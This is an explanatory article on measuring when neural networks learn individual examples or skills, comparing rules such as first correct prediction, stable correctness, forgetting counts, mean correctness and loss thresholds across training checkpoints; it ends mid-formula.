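# Measuring when a neural network has learned an example or skill

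## What a training run records and what learning time means

A neural network learns different abilities at different times during training. For example, a language model can copy a string of letters early on but can do multistep arithmetic only much later. Ranking examples or skills by when a network got them right gives its learning order. Researchers have repeatedly reported that separate networks learn in much the same order, even when they differ in size and training data. This ranking requires a learning time for each example or skill, which is the point in training when it first meets a stated rule for being learned. Researchers compute this time from tests run during training rather than observing it directly, and they have choices in both how they test and how they compute it.

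### How a network trains

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and updates them repeatedly. For each update, the computer runs the network on a batch of training examples and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the network gave little probability to the right answers. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to shift each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Each update is called a step, and a run (one complete training) can take a million steps.

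For a language model, an example is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word, together with the text before it. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss on the token *w* that really came next is the surprisal of that token:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ P(*w* | preceding text)

Loss is measured here in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one that it gave 1/1,024 has a loss of ten. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over that many tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, so training starts at roughly that loss.

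Accuracy is a cruder measure because it records only whether the network's top choice is right, not how close the choice was. A model that moves the correct token from 50,257th place to second has improved greatly, but its accuracy is still zero. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested whether models could continue a random sequence that had already appeared once in the same text. In the run they plotted, accuracy improved slightly later than the correct token's average rank did.

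Researchers follow a training run by saving copies of the model at successive points, called checkpoints, and testing each one. Most developers publish only the final model, so studies of learning order in large language models rely on a few open families, especially OLMo and Pythia. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all its intermediate checkpoints, and *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of experimental language models, includes 386 saved training states.

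Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and, usually, the order of the data. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, keeping the corpus and all settings the same. By the end of training, models with different seeds agreed only moderately in their answers to two sets of science questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. The order in which a single run learns may be partly due to its seed.

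### A record of right and wrong answers

Suppose two training runs of the same network differ only in their random seed. Each run has eight checkpoints, from 0 (the untrained network) to 7 (the end of training). At each checkpoint, the network answers the same five yes-or-no questions, and each answer is recorded as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Run | Example | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
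| Seed 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 1 | C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 1 | D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 1 | E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed 2 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 2 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seed 2 | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
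| Seed 2 | E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks learn A before B, and they keep getting each one right once they have learned it. Answers to C switch back and forth between right and wrong. D starts out right in seed 1 by luck, since a network with random weights still gives an answer, and a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. Neither network learns E, which may be too hard or may be mislabeled.

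Real records contain all of these rows, and how many are clean depends heavily on the data. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, kept a right-or-wrong record for every training image in two standard collections. Of the handwritten digits, 91.7% stayed right in all five runs once the network first got them right, compared with 31.3% of the small color photographs.

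Flickering is common in language models too. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes individual test questions that a 13-billion-parameter model alternately got right and wrong over long stretches of training. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on reasoning problems and counted the questions a model got right at some checkpoint but wrong at the last. These made up 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing probably accounts for much of the highest figure, which comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options. Someone guessing independently at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once about 90% of the time.

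A model can also get many rows right at once by luck. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ from their tests because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. A model that has swung to answering "yes" gets every "yes" question right without having learned any of them.

A learning time summarizes a whole row of the table, and its value depends on the rule used. For row A in seed 1, any sensible rule gives checkpoint 2. For row C in the same run, first correct prediction (the earliest checkpoint with a right answer) gives checkpoint 1, while stable correctness (the earliest checkpoint from which the model stays right until training ends) gives checkpoint 6. Row E has no learning time.

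The ones and zeros also make learning look more sudden than it may have been. Suppose that in seed 1 the network's probability for the right answer to B was 0.20, 0.28, 0.36, 0.45, 0.54, 0.66, 0.80, 0.90 at successive checkpoints. Plotted against training time, these values form a learning curve, which here rises gradually. B changes from 0 to 1 at checkpoint 4 only because the network's yes-or-no answer changes when the probability passes one half. With a cut-off of 0.80, B would count as learned at checkpoint 6. Some real curves rise or drop sharply, and the choice of cut-off matters less for those.

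Measuring surprisal instead of whether a model's answers are right or wrong shows gradual learning, but it does not determine when the model learned something. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same surprisal in different ways, such as by knowing that a word is frequent or by working out that it fits the context. Also, a model's lowest surprisal on a token is only its best performance on that token, which may still be poor.

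### Training examples, held-out examples and skills

The meaning of a learning time depends partly on whether the network trains on the recorded examples. Toneva and colleagues tracked training examples, which a network can memorize, so the learning times they measured may partly reflect when and how often each example appeared. This effect can be strong. In some runs, *Hubble* (2025) inserted 256 copies of chosen passages into one stretch of training. The model's memory of the passages improved as the copies appeared, peaked after the last of them, and then faded.

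A held-out example never appears in training, so a right answer must come from what the network learned from other data, unless it guessed correctly or saw a duplicate. Chang and colleagues followed a million held-out tokens, many of which had sudden rises and falls in surprisal at similar points in all five training runs. Each run saw the data in a different order, so the particular text in one batch did not cause these changes.

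A skill is measured less directly than a single example. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured skills with 91 small tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", or into "RUNNING", which combines two operations. Each task's row gives the fraction of its items that the model got right at each checkpoint. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the model has firmly learned half the items or that it alternates between right and wrong answers on all of them, and a skill's learning time does not distinguish the two. Accuracy is also coarse on small tasks. Most tasks have between 10 and 200 items, but one has only five, so its accuracy can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

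### Steps, tokens and epochs

Training time needs a clock. For image classifiers it is often the epoch, one full pass through the training data, and Toneva and colleagues trained on their photographs for 200 epochs. Pythia models go through their corpus of 300 billion tokens about once, so for them epochs are useless and researchers count steps or tokens. The two are easy to convert:

tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

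Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Each step for the models of Chang and colleagues uses 256 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 33,000. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has therefore been trained on 64 times as many tokens as one of theirs.

Within one model the choice of clock cannot change the order. Going from steps to tokens, or to the logarithm of steps, stretches some parts of the time axis and squeezes others, but it never moves one example past another. Comparisons of absolute timing between models have no such protection. Aoyama and colleagues studied when models form induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. For batch size *B* and context size *C* (the number of tokens per sequence), they fitted

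steps = *T* / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)  and  tokens = *T* · *B*^0.63 · *C*^0.38

where *T* is a constant. Raising the batch size from 16 to 512 then cuts the steps needed by a factor of about 3.6 and multiplies the tokens needed by about 8.9. The small-batch model is the slower learner on one clock and the faster on the other.

When researchers average learning times over runs, the order of examples can depend on whether they measure time in steps or in logarithms of steps. Suppose a network learns one example at step 100 in one run and step 10,000 in another, and learns a second example at step 2,000 in both. The first example ranks later than the second if they average the steps, which gives 5,050, but earlier if they average the logarithms, which corresponds to step 1,000.

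Learning time also depends on the planned length of the run. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with separate models that finished training at 20 and 40 billion. The checkpoints consistently scored lower. A finished model has completed its learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage of training, while a mid-run checkpoint has not. A model can therefore have learned a skill by 20 billion tokens in a run planned to end there, but not by the same point in a longer run.

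### Checkpoint spacing

A learning time is only as precise as the gap between checkpoints, and these gaps vary enormously. If a network fails a question at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, the change happened somewhere in between. Two examples learned in the same gap therefore get the same learning time.

| Checkpoints | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues (222 per run) | 100 steps at the start (3.3 million tokens), growing to 25,000 steps at the end (about 820 million tokens) |
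| Pythia (154 per run) | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) |
| Liu and colleagues | about 20 billion tokens |
| SwaFlow, as released | mostly 40 billion tokens |

A Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 20 billion, has about 15 possible learning times. Liu and colleagues had to assign learning times to 91 tasks, so many tasks had to tie. Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss changes early in training. According to earlier work, induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues left out OLMo models, whose first checkpoint after the start comes at 4 billion.

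Wide gaps between checkpoints also change how a row looks. If we keep only checkpoints 0, 2, 4 and 6 from the table above, example C's row in seed 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, which looks like a clean, late success. In seed 2 it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, as if the network had learned the example and then lost it. Toneva and colleagues faced the same problem because they tested each image only when it came up in training, so they describe their count of right-to-wrong changes as a lower bound. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which dates abilities in seventeen public runs, therefore refers to the first "sampled" crossing of a threshold and warns that the crossing may not last.

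Testing a model at more checkpoints reduces ties in learning time, but it also gives a skill just below its cut-off more chances to cross it by luck, and so to cross it sooner. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on one science benchmark varied by 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of training.

### Models or measurement

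If we date learning by the first correct prediction, the order of the examples in the table is D, C, A, B in seed 1 and A, C, B, D in seed 2. If we date it by stable correctness, the order is A, B, D, C in both seeds. Both rules use the same recorded predictions, so whether the two runs appear to learn the examples in the same order depends on the rule.

The definition of "learned" also affects results at full scale. Liu and colleagues compared learning orders between pairs of language models using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. When they counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint above 50% accuracy, the average correlation over 36 pairs was 0.86. When they set the threshold at 80% of each model's own best score on the task, the average fell to 0.50. Apparent agreement between two models' learning orders may therefore come partly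 from how learning is measured.

Some of the similarity in learning order between runs surely comes from the models. Chang and colleagues compared whole surprisal curves rather than learning times, and found that a token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. That is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about order than it looks, because two curves can be close simply when the token is equally hard to predict in both runs, even if the models learned it at different times.

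## First correct prediction and stable correctness

The two seeds in the table of right and wrong answers give different learning orders if we date each example by its first right answer, but the same order if we date it from when the answer stays right. Researchers use both rules, along with two compromises. One counts an example as learned after several right answers in a row, and the other measures the share of right answers over the whole run.

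### Four rules

A run has *T* checkpoints, numbered from 0 to *T* − 1, and the network answers each example once at each checkpoint. Let *c*(*t*) be 1 if it answers a given example correctly at checkpoint *t* and 0 otherwise.

- First correct prediction: *F* is the smallest *t* with *c*(*t*) = 1.
- Stable correctness: *S* is the smallest *t* such that *c*(*s*) = 1 for every *s* from *t* to *T* − 1.
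- *k* correct checkpoints in a row: *R*ₖ is the smallest *t* with *c*(*t*) = *c*(*t* + 1) = … = *c*(*t* + *k* − 1) = 1.
- Mean correctness: *M* is the sum of all the *c*(*t*), divided by *T*.

Mean correctness is a fraction rather than a checkpoint, and it is higher for examples learned earlier. Suppose a network is wrong about an example at every checkpoint before *t* and right from *t* onward. Then *T* − *t* of its *T* answers are right, so

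*M* = (*T* − *t*)/*T* = 1 − *t*/*T*

Example A in seed 1 switches from incorrect to correct at checkpoint 2 of 8, so its mean correctness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Solving for the learning time gives *T*(1 − *M*), where *T* is the number of checkpoints and *M* is the mean correctness. When an example switches once and stays correct, as this one does, all four rules give the same information.

The measures differ when a wrong answer follows a right one in the row. *T*(1 − *M*), the learning time implied by mean correctness, is the number of wrong answers in the row. It always lies between *F* and *S*, because every answer before *F* is wrong and every wrong answer comes before *S*. *R*ₖ also lies between them if the row ends with at least *k* right answers. It equals *F* when *k* = 1 and moves toward *S* as *k* increases. The gap between *F* and *S* therefore limits how much the choice of measure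 can change an example's learning time.

### The same answers under each rule

| Rule | Seed 1: A, B, C, D | Order in seed 1 | Seed 2: A, B, C, D | Order in seed 2 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 2, 4, 1, 0 | D, C, A, B | 1, 3, 2, 5 | A, C, B, D | −0.4 |
| Two in a row | 2, 4, 6, 5 | A, B, D, C | 1, 3, 4, 5 | A, B, C, D | 0.8 |
| Three in a row | 2, 4, none, 5 | A, B, D | 1, 3, none, 5 | A, B, D | 1 |
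| Stable | 2, 4, 6, 5 | A, B, D, C | 1, 3, 7, 5 | A, B, D, C | 1 |
| Mean correctness | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | A, then B, C and D tied | 0.875, 0.625, 0.5, 0.375 | A, B, C, D | 0.77 |

Example E has no learning time in either seed, and its mean correctness is 0. For the other four examples, agreement between the seeds ranges from −0.4 to 1, depending on the rule.

There is some reason to doubt the perfect scores. The three-in-a-row criterion gives perfect agreement partly because it excludes C, the example that switches most often between right and wrong. Stable correctness includes C, but C's date in seed 2 is based on a single right answer at checkpoint 7, the last one. With one more checkpoint, C might have had a later date.

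Mean correctness ties B, C and D in seed 1, even though B becomes correct halfway through and stays correct, C switches back and forth between right and wrong, and D is right by chance at the start, then wrong until late in training. The tie depends on counting checkpoint 0, where the network is untrained. Without it, D falls to 3/7, while B and C both have 4/7.

### Lucky guesses

First correct prediction gives a false learning time when a network guesses right by luck. Suppose an untrained network picks one of ten classes at random, independently at each check. The probability that it is right at least once in *n* checks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.41 for five checks and 0.65 for ten. After ten checks, about two-thirds of the examples will have a learning time even though the network has learned nothing, and the order of those times will be random. On yes-or-no questions, five checks are enough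 to give 97% of the examples a learning time.

Requiring *k* correct answers in a row rules out most lucky guesses when there are many classes. A network guessing at random among ten classes gets three in a row somewhere in ten checks only about 0.7% of the time, compared with about 51% for yes-or-no questions. A larger *k* makes lucky streaks rarer, but it also leaves more examples without a recorded learning time, because a network that learns an example in the last *k* − 1 checkpoints cannot complete the streak.

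These figures assume that the guesses at different checks are independent, but a network's answers at neighboring checkpoints are correlated because its weights change only a little between them. If the answer never changed over the five checks, the chance of guessing correctly at least once would be 0.10 rather than 0.41.

An experiment by Toneva and colleagues suggests how strong this correlation can be. They updated a copy of an image classifier with shuffled gradients, which kept the updates at their usual size but pointed them in useless directions. Over 200 passes through ten-class data, a classifier that guessed independently each time would go from right to wrong about 18 times per image, but the copy did so at most twice. The probabilities above therefore only illustrate how the rule fails.

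Correlation between nearby checkpoints also weakens the *k*-in-a-row rule. Pythia's first checkpoints after the start are at steps 1, 2 and 4, when the network has barely changed, so three correct answers in a row there are hardly better evidence than one. Late in the same run, three in a row covers 2,000 steps, so the same *k* can be a much more demanding test.

As on the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, a network can be right for long stretches because it has a default answer. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 100 small networks to tell apart images of five kinds of small mammal. Early in training, the only images that all the networks got right came from two of the five classes, apparently because the networks used only some of the labels at first. If a network labels nearly every image a squirrel for several epochs, nearly every squirrel image will pass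 a test that requires three correct predictions in a row. If many networks start with the same default, their first correct predictions will agree mostly because of that default, rather than because the networks recognize individual images.

### Errors after learning

Lucky early predictions don't affect stable correctness, but a single late error can move an example's stable learning time by most of the run. Suppose a network has learned an example but still gets it wrong at 2% of checks, independently. In a long run, its last error falls on average about 1/0.02 = 50 checks before the end, and the probability of no error in the final 150 checks is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05. With 1,000 checks, the stable learning time will be around check 950, whether the network learned the example at check 100 or at check 600. If training stops at 500 checks instead, an example learned at check 100 will have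 a stable learning time around check 450.

When a network still gets an example wrong occasionally, stable correctness measures how often those errors occur. An example with a 1% error rate gets a date about 100 checks before the end of training, and one with a 5% error rate gets a date about 20 checks before the end, so the example with fewer errors seems to have been learned earlier. Different seeds may reproduce this order well if the same examples are error-prone in every run, but that agreement would reflect error rates late in training rather than the time of learning.

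Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of an image classifier for 160 epochs and compared several ways of scoring each training image. Most scores varied less between runs for easy images than for hard ones. The date of stable correctness was an exception, as we would expect if one stray error can put even an easy image last in the learning order. These dates and the counts of right-to-wrong changes also varied together from run to run. The count from one run predicted that run's dates better than an average over many runs did.

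The assumption of a constant, independent 2% error probability did not hold in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, where errors came in clusters. Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, and tested every training image after every epoch. Among images that a network lost at least once, a right answer turned wrong at the next epoch with probability 0.020 to 0.051, depending on the network and the data, while a wrong answer stayed wrong with probability 0.30 to 0.53. An error was therefore many times more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one, whereas independent errors would be equally likely after either.

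Clustering does not solve the problem with stable correctness. The chance of getting through 150 checks without a new error depends only on how often right answers turn wrong, and at a rate of 2% it is still about 0.05. But the problem is probably milder for most images. Daga and Ramu's rates leave out the images that the networks never forgot, which were 55% to 77% of the total. Their runs were also short, at 17 to 50 epochs, and an image with a 2% rate has about a 45% chance of getting through 40 epochs without an error. The rate may also fall late in training, when a typical learning-rate schedule makes the updates smaller.

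An example that the network gets wrong at the last checkpoint has no stable learning time, however often the network got it right before. This can affect many held-out examples. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Trivial or impossible*. All 13 got the same 14.3% of the held-out images wrong. Those images have no stable learning time in any of the networks, but they do have a time of first correct prediction in any network that got them right even once during training.

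### Forgetting events

Toneva and colleagues counted these late errors. If the network gets an image wrong on one test and right on the next, they call the change a learning event. They call the opposite change a forgetting event. An image's first learning event is its first correct prediction. An image is "unforgettable" if the network gets it right at some point and never gets it wrong afterward. For these images, *F* and *S* are equal.

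Testing every image after every update would have taken far too much computation, so each image was tested once per epoch, just before the network trained on it again. The images may also have looked different at each test, because the training procedure altered them at random and masked out a patch of each. If so, some forgetting events occurred only because the network was tested on a harder version of the same image. Daga and Ramu avoided this by testing on unaltered images.

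As reported earlier, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 31.3% of the small color photographs in the ten-class CIFAR-10 were unforgettable. Scrambling the digits' pixels in the same way for every image lowered their share to 75.3%. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images of each, only 7.6% were unforgettable. First correct prediction and stable correctness therefore give the same date for nearly every MNIST image, so a study of learning order could use either there, but they give different dates for most CIFAR-100 images.

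The dates of first correct prediction and stable correctness can differ and still rank images similarly, if the images a network first gets right late are also the ones it keeps forgetting. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the time of an image's first learning event and its number of forgetting events. Images learned late do tend to be less stable, but the relation is loose. Many of the images that the network later forgot were ones it first got right within three or four presentations, and changing the rule can shift their dates a lot.

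*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) studied networks that generate artificial rows of data. The networks memorized the 5% of training rows they memorized most earlier than other rows, but also began to lose them earlier and lost them more often. Part of this is automatic, since a network cannot lose a row it never memorized. Still, such rows could rank early when ordered by when they were first memorized and late when ordered by when they were memorized for good.

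Hacohen and colleagues, who use stable correctness to date when each example is learned, report that networks rarely misclassify an example after learning it. This seems to contradict the low figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The likely explanation is that their evidence is the share of many networks that classify an image correctly at each stage of training, which can hide forgetting in individual networks. If each of 100 networks misclassifies an image at 2% of epochs, but at different epochs, that share stays near 98% throughout and the image never seems to be forgotten.

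Images that the network never gets right also have no forgetting events, so a forgetting count needs a special rule for them. Toneva and colleagues rank them as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often, and *Data Pruning* (2026), which uses the count to help decide which training images to discard, does the same. Some of the images ranked as most forgotten are impossible to learn. The top 36 in CIFAR-100 all appear more than once with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby", so a network that gives the same answer for both copies must get at least one wrong.

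Although lucky guesses can distort it, first correct prediction was fairly consistent between seeds in Daga and Ramu's comparison. The epoch of the first correct prediction had a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.72 between runs, compared with 0.37 to 0.56 for the number of forgetting events. Lucky guesses probably mattered less there than they would in a network trained from scratch on a few classes, because the bird photographs cover 200 species and the networks started with useful features from pretraining.

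### Averaging over the whole run

Mean correctness is less sensitive to a single lucky guess or late error, because either one changes it by only 1/*T*. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) argues that training fluctuates too much for any single epoch to be reliable, so its method also uses a total. It sums a measure of the network's uncertainty over every epoch, with a plus sign when the network's answer matches the label and a minus sign when it does not.

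Mean correctness doesn't separate how late a network learns an example from how often it gets the example wrong afterward. If a network is wrong about an example until time *t* in a run of length *T*, and right with probability *a* afterward, its expected mean correctness is *a*(1 − *t*/*T*). Suppose the network learns one example a tenth of the way through the run and then gets it right 80% of the time. Its expected mean correctness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the same as for an example that the network learns 28% of the way through and always gets right afterward. If the run were twice as long, the first example would score 0.76 and the second 0.86, even though the network learned the second one later.

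*Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image classifiers in scientific fields, uses average accuracy over training, which it calls "learning speed", as one of its measures of how hard an image is. An image that the network learns late can get the same score as one that it learns early but classifies inconsistently afterward. The study tested its networks at only ten checkpoints, so an image's score can take just 11 values and many images must tie. Hacohen and colleagues' accessibility score has finer steps because it averages over networks as well as epochs.

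The rules still produce broadly similar rankings in a large dataset. Kwok and colleagues averaged each of their scores over 40 runs, including mean correctness, forgetting counts and stable dates. Every pair of averaged scores had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single underlying scale of difficulty accounted for about 85% of the variation. The choice of rule therefore matters less for separating easy images from hard ones than for ordering images of similar difficulty or reading the order from a single run.

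### Which answer counts as right

All of these rules compare the network's answer with a reference answer, usually the dataset label. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) instead uses the network's own final answer. It defines "iteration learned" as the step τ at which the network switches to its final answer and keeps it until training ends. If the answer never changes, τ is 0.

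This definition gives every example a learning time, including held-out examples that the network ends up getting wrong. Baldock and colleagues made the same choice for prediction depth, a measure of how early in its layers a network settles on its answer, and explained that using the true class would require a separate rule for wrong answers. As a result, a wrong answer can count as learned. One of their networks reached 45% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so for more than half of the held-out images, its "iteration learned" is the time at which it settled on a wrong answer. They describe the measure as showing when an answer stops changing, and it is sensible for that purpose, but it does not show when the network learned the right answer.

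A mislabeled image shows the difference. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", and the network's answers at checkpoints 0 to 9 are frog, cat, cat, cat, cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog.

| Answer counted as right | First correct | Two in a row | Stable | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label, "dog" | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.3 |
| What the photograph shows, "cat" | 1 | 1 | none | 0.6 |

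The network's final answer is "dog", so the photograph's iteration learned is 8, the same as stable correctness judged by the label. If training had stopped after checkpoint 5, the final answer would be "cat" and the iteration learned would be 1. It would also be 1 if the photograph were held out and the network, never having trained on the wrong label, kept answering "cat". In both cases, the photograph would have no learning time judged by the label, but its iteration learned would make it one of the easiest images in the set.

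Real networks go through roughly this sequence. When Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the network first put the mislabeled images in their original classes and only later learned the random labels. *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that the error on mislabeled training images fell to zero between about epochs 70 and 200. Networks can also forget the assigned labels after first learning them. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, none of the mislabeled images were unforgettable.

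This delay makes learning times useful for finding wrong labels. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) defined an image's learning time as the first time the network had predicted its given label for *k* epochs in a row. They recorded the end of the streak, so each time is *k* − 1 epochs later than *R*ₖ, but the order of the images is the same. In a set of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40% random labels, 96.4% of the last 15,000 images to reach such a streak were mislabeled, compared with 75.7% of the 15,000 images ranked last by loss. A late learning time by this measure may therefore reflect the label more than the difficulty of the image.

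An untrained network can also match wrong labels by chance sometimes. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) therefore dates memorization for the group rather than for single examples. It finds the epoch at which the fraction of memorized wrong labels is lowest and, from then on, looks for the first epochs at which that fraction reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, so earlier matches don't affect the dates.

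## Loss thresholds and fitted learning curves

Accuracy is an especially coarse measure of a language model's learning, because several next tokens usually make sense. After "She put the cup on the", a good model might give "table" a probability of 0.3 and "counter" 0.15. If the text continued with "counter", the model's top choice would be wrong, and "counter" might never be assigned a learning time, even though the model had learned a lot about where people put cups. Researchers therefore usually use loss to decide when a model has learned a token.

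Chang and colleagues measured surprisal rather than probability because most next-token probabilities are tiny. Raising a token's probability from 1/50,000 to 1/500 adds only 0.002 but lowers its surprisal by 6.6 bits. Going from 1/500 to 1/5 lowers surprisal by another 6.6 bits, although this later improvement changes the model's writing far more. Surprisal therefore gives a lot of weight to early progress that hardly shows in a model's output.

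### Absolute and relative thresholds

Under a loss rule, an item counts as learned when its loss first falls to a cutoff, *c*. An absolute threshold uses the same *c*, such as 3 bits, for every item and model. A relative threshold sets *c* separately for each model and item, at a fixed fraction (usually half) of the way from the starting loss to the lowest loss the model reaches on that item.

Suppose an item's loss starts at *L*₀ and falls exponentially toward a floor *F*:

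*L*(*t*) = *F* + (*L*₀ − *F*) · e^(−*t*/τ)

The time constant τ sets the speed. Each time τ passes, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks to about 37% of what it was. To find when the loss reaches *c*, we set *L*(*t*) = *c*, subtract *F* from both sides and take logarithms:

*t* = τ ln((*L*₀ − *F*)/(*c* − *F*))

There is a solution only if *c* is above *F*. At the halfway point, *c* − *F* is half of *L*₀ − *F*, so

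*t* = τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ

For curves of this shape, the time to reach a relative threshold depends only on how fast the loss falls, while the time to reach an absolute threshold also depends on the starting loss and the floor.

For example, two items might both start at a loss of 10. Item A's loss falls quickly to a high floor (τ = 1, *F* = 2.5), and item B's loss falls slowly to zero (τ = 2, *F* = 0).

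| Rule | Time for A | Time for B | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5 | 1.10 | 1.39 | A |
| Loss of 3 | 2.71 | 2.41 | B |
| Loss of 2 | never | 3.22 | B |
| Halfway to the floor | 0.69 | 1.39 | A |
| 90% of the way to the floor | 2.30 | 4.61 | A |

The two curves cross at time 2.20, when both losses are 3.33. With an absolute threshold above 3.33, A is learned first, and with one below it, B is learned first. With a relative threshold, A is learned first whatever the fraction.

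Which order is better depends on why A's loss stops at 2.5, which the loss curve alone doesn't show. If the loss is in bits, the model ends up giving A's token a probability of about 0.18. The text may be so unpredictable at this point that no model could do better. In that case, the model learned A quickly and completely, and an absolute threshold of 2 wrongly counts A as unlearned. Or a larger model might reach zero, which would mean this one has learned only part of what there is to learn.

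Relative thresholds can also mislead when we compare models. Suppose a small model's loss on some item falls from 10 to a floor of 8 with τ = 1, and a large model's falls from 10 to a floor of 2 with τ = 1.5. The large model has the lower loss at every time after the start. But the small model gets halfway to its floor at time 0.69 and the large model at 1.04, so the small model appears to learn the item first.

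A relative date can also change if training continues while the loss is still falling. If B's run stopped at time 3, its lowest loss would be 2.23, and it would pass its halfway point of 6.12 at time 0.98. In a much longer run, the date moves to 1.39, although the early part of the curve is the same.

### Age of acquisition

The best-known relative threshold comes from research on child language, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children produce it. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) adapted this definition to GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older kind of network.

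1. Take the words on a standard checklist that parents fill in about their children's vocabulary, and keep the 611 of 651 that are single tokens.
2. Find up to 512 occurrences of each word in held-out text, each with at least eight tokens of context. Every word had at least 100.
3. At about 200 points in training, most of them early, average the model's surprisal over these occurrences.
4. Fit a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the averages.
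5. Set the cut-off halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model attained on the word.
6. Find the training step at which the sigmoid crosses the cut-off. The age of acquisition is the base-10 logarithm of that step.

For the word "for" in one of the LSTMs, a random guess has a surprisal of 14.9 bits and the model's best was 4.4 bits, which puts the cut-off at 9.65 bits. By this measure, the model has acquired "for" once it gives the word a probability of about 1/800 in places where it is the next word.

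Chang and Bergen found that using the sigmoid's own midpoint to mark when a word was learned can fail badly. The measurements for the word "for" covered only part of an S-shape, so they did not constrain the curve's upper end, and the fit placed it at 156,753.5 bits. The midpoint then fell at 10^−9.6 steps, before the first update. The surprisal of a random guess gives the curve a sensible starting level.

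The point at which a model's surprisal is halfway down is only loosely comparable to the point at which half of children produce a word. The measure for children counts how many learners have passed a test. The model is a single learner that has made half of its eventual improvement, and no criterion has been set for knowing the word.

Chang and Bergen also tried cut-offs at every 10% instead of only 50%. Nearly all of the relations they had found between age of acquisition and properties such as a word's length kept the same direction. This is reassuring about broad trends, but the order of individual words can still change. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted the same kind of sigmoid but studied its slope instead of the point where it crosses a cut-off. If *p* is the fraction of the total improvement a model has made on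 a word after *D* tokens of training, and *D*₅₀ is the number of tokens at the sigmoid's midpoint, the curve can be written as

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*D*/*D*₅₀)^κ

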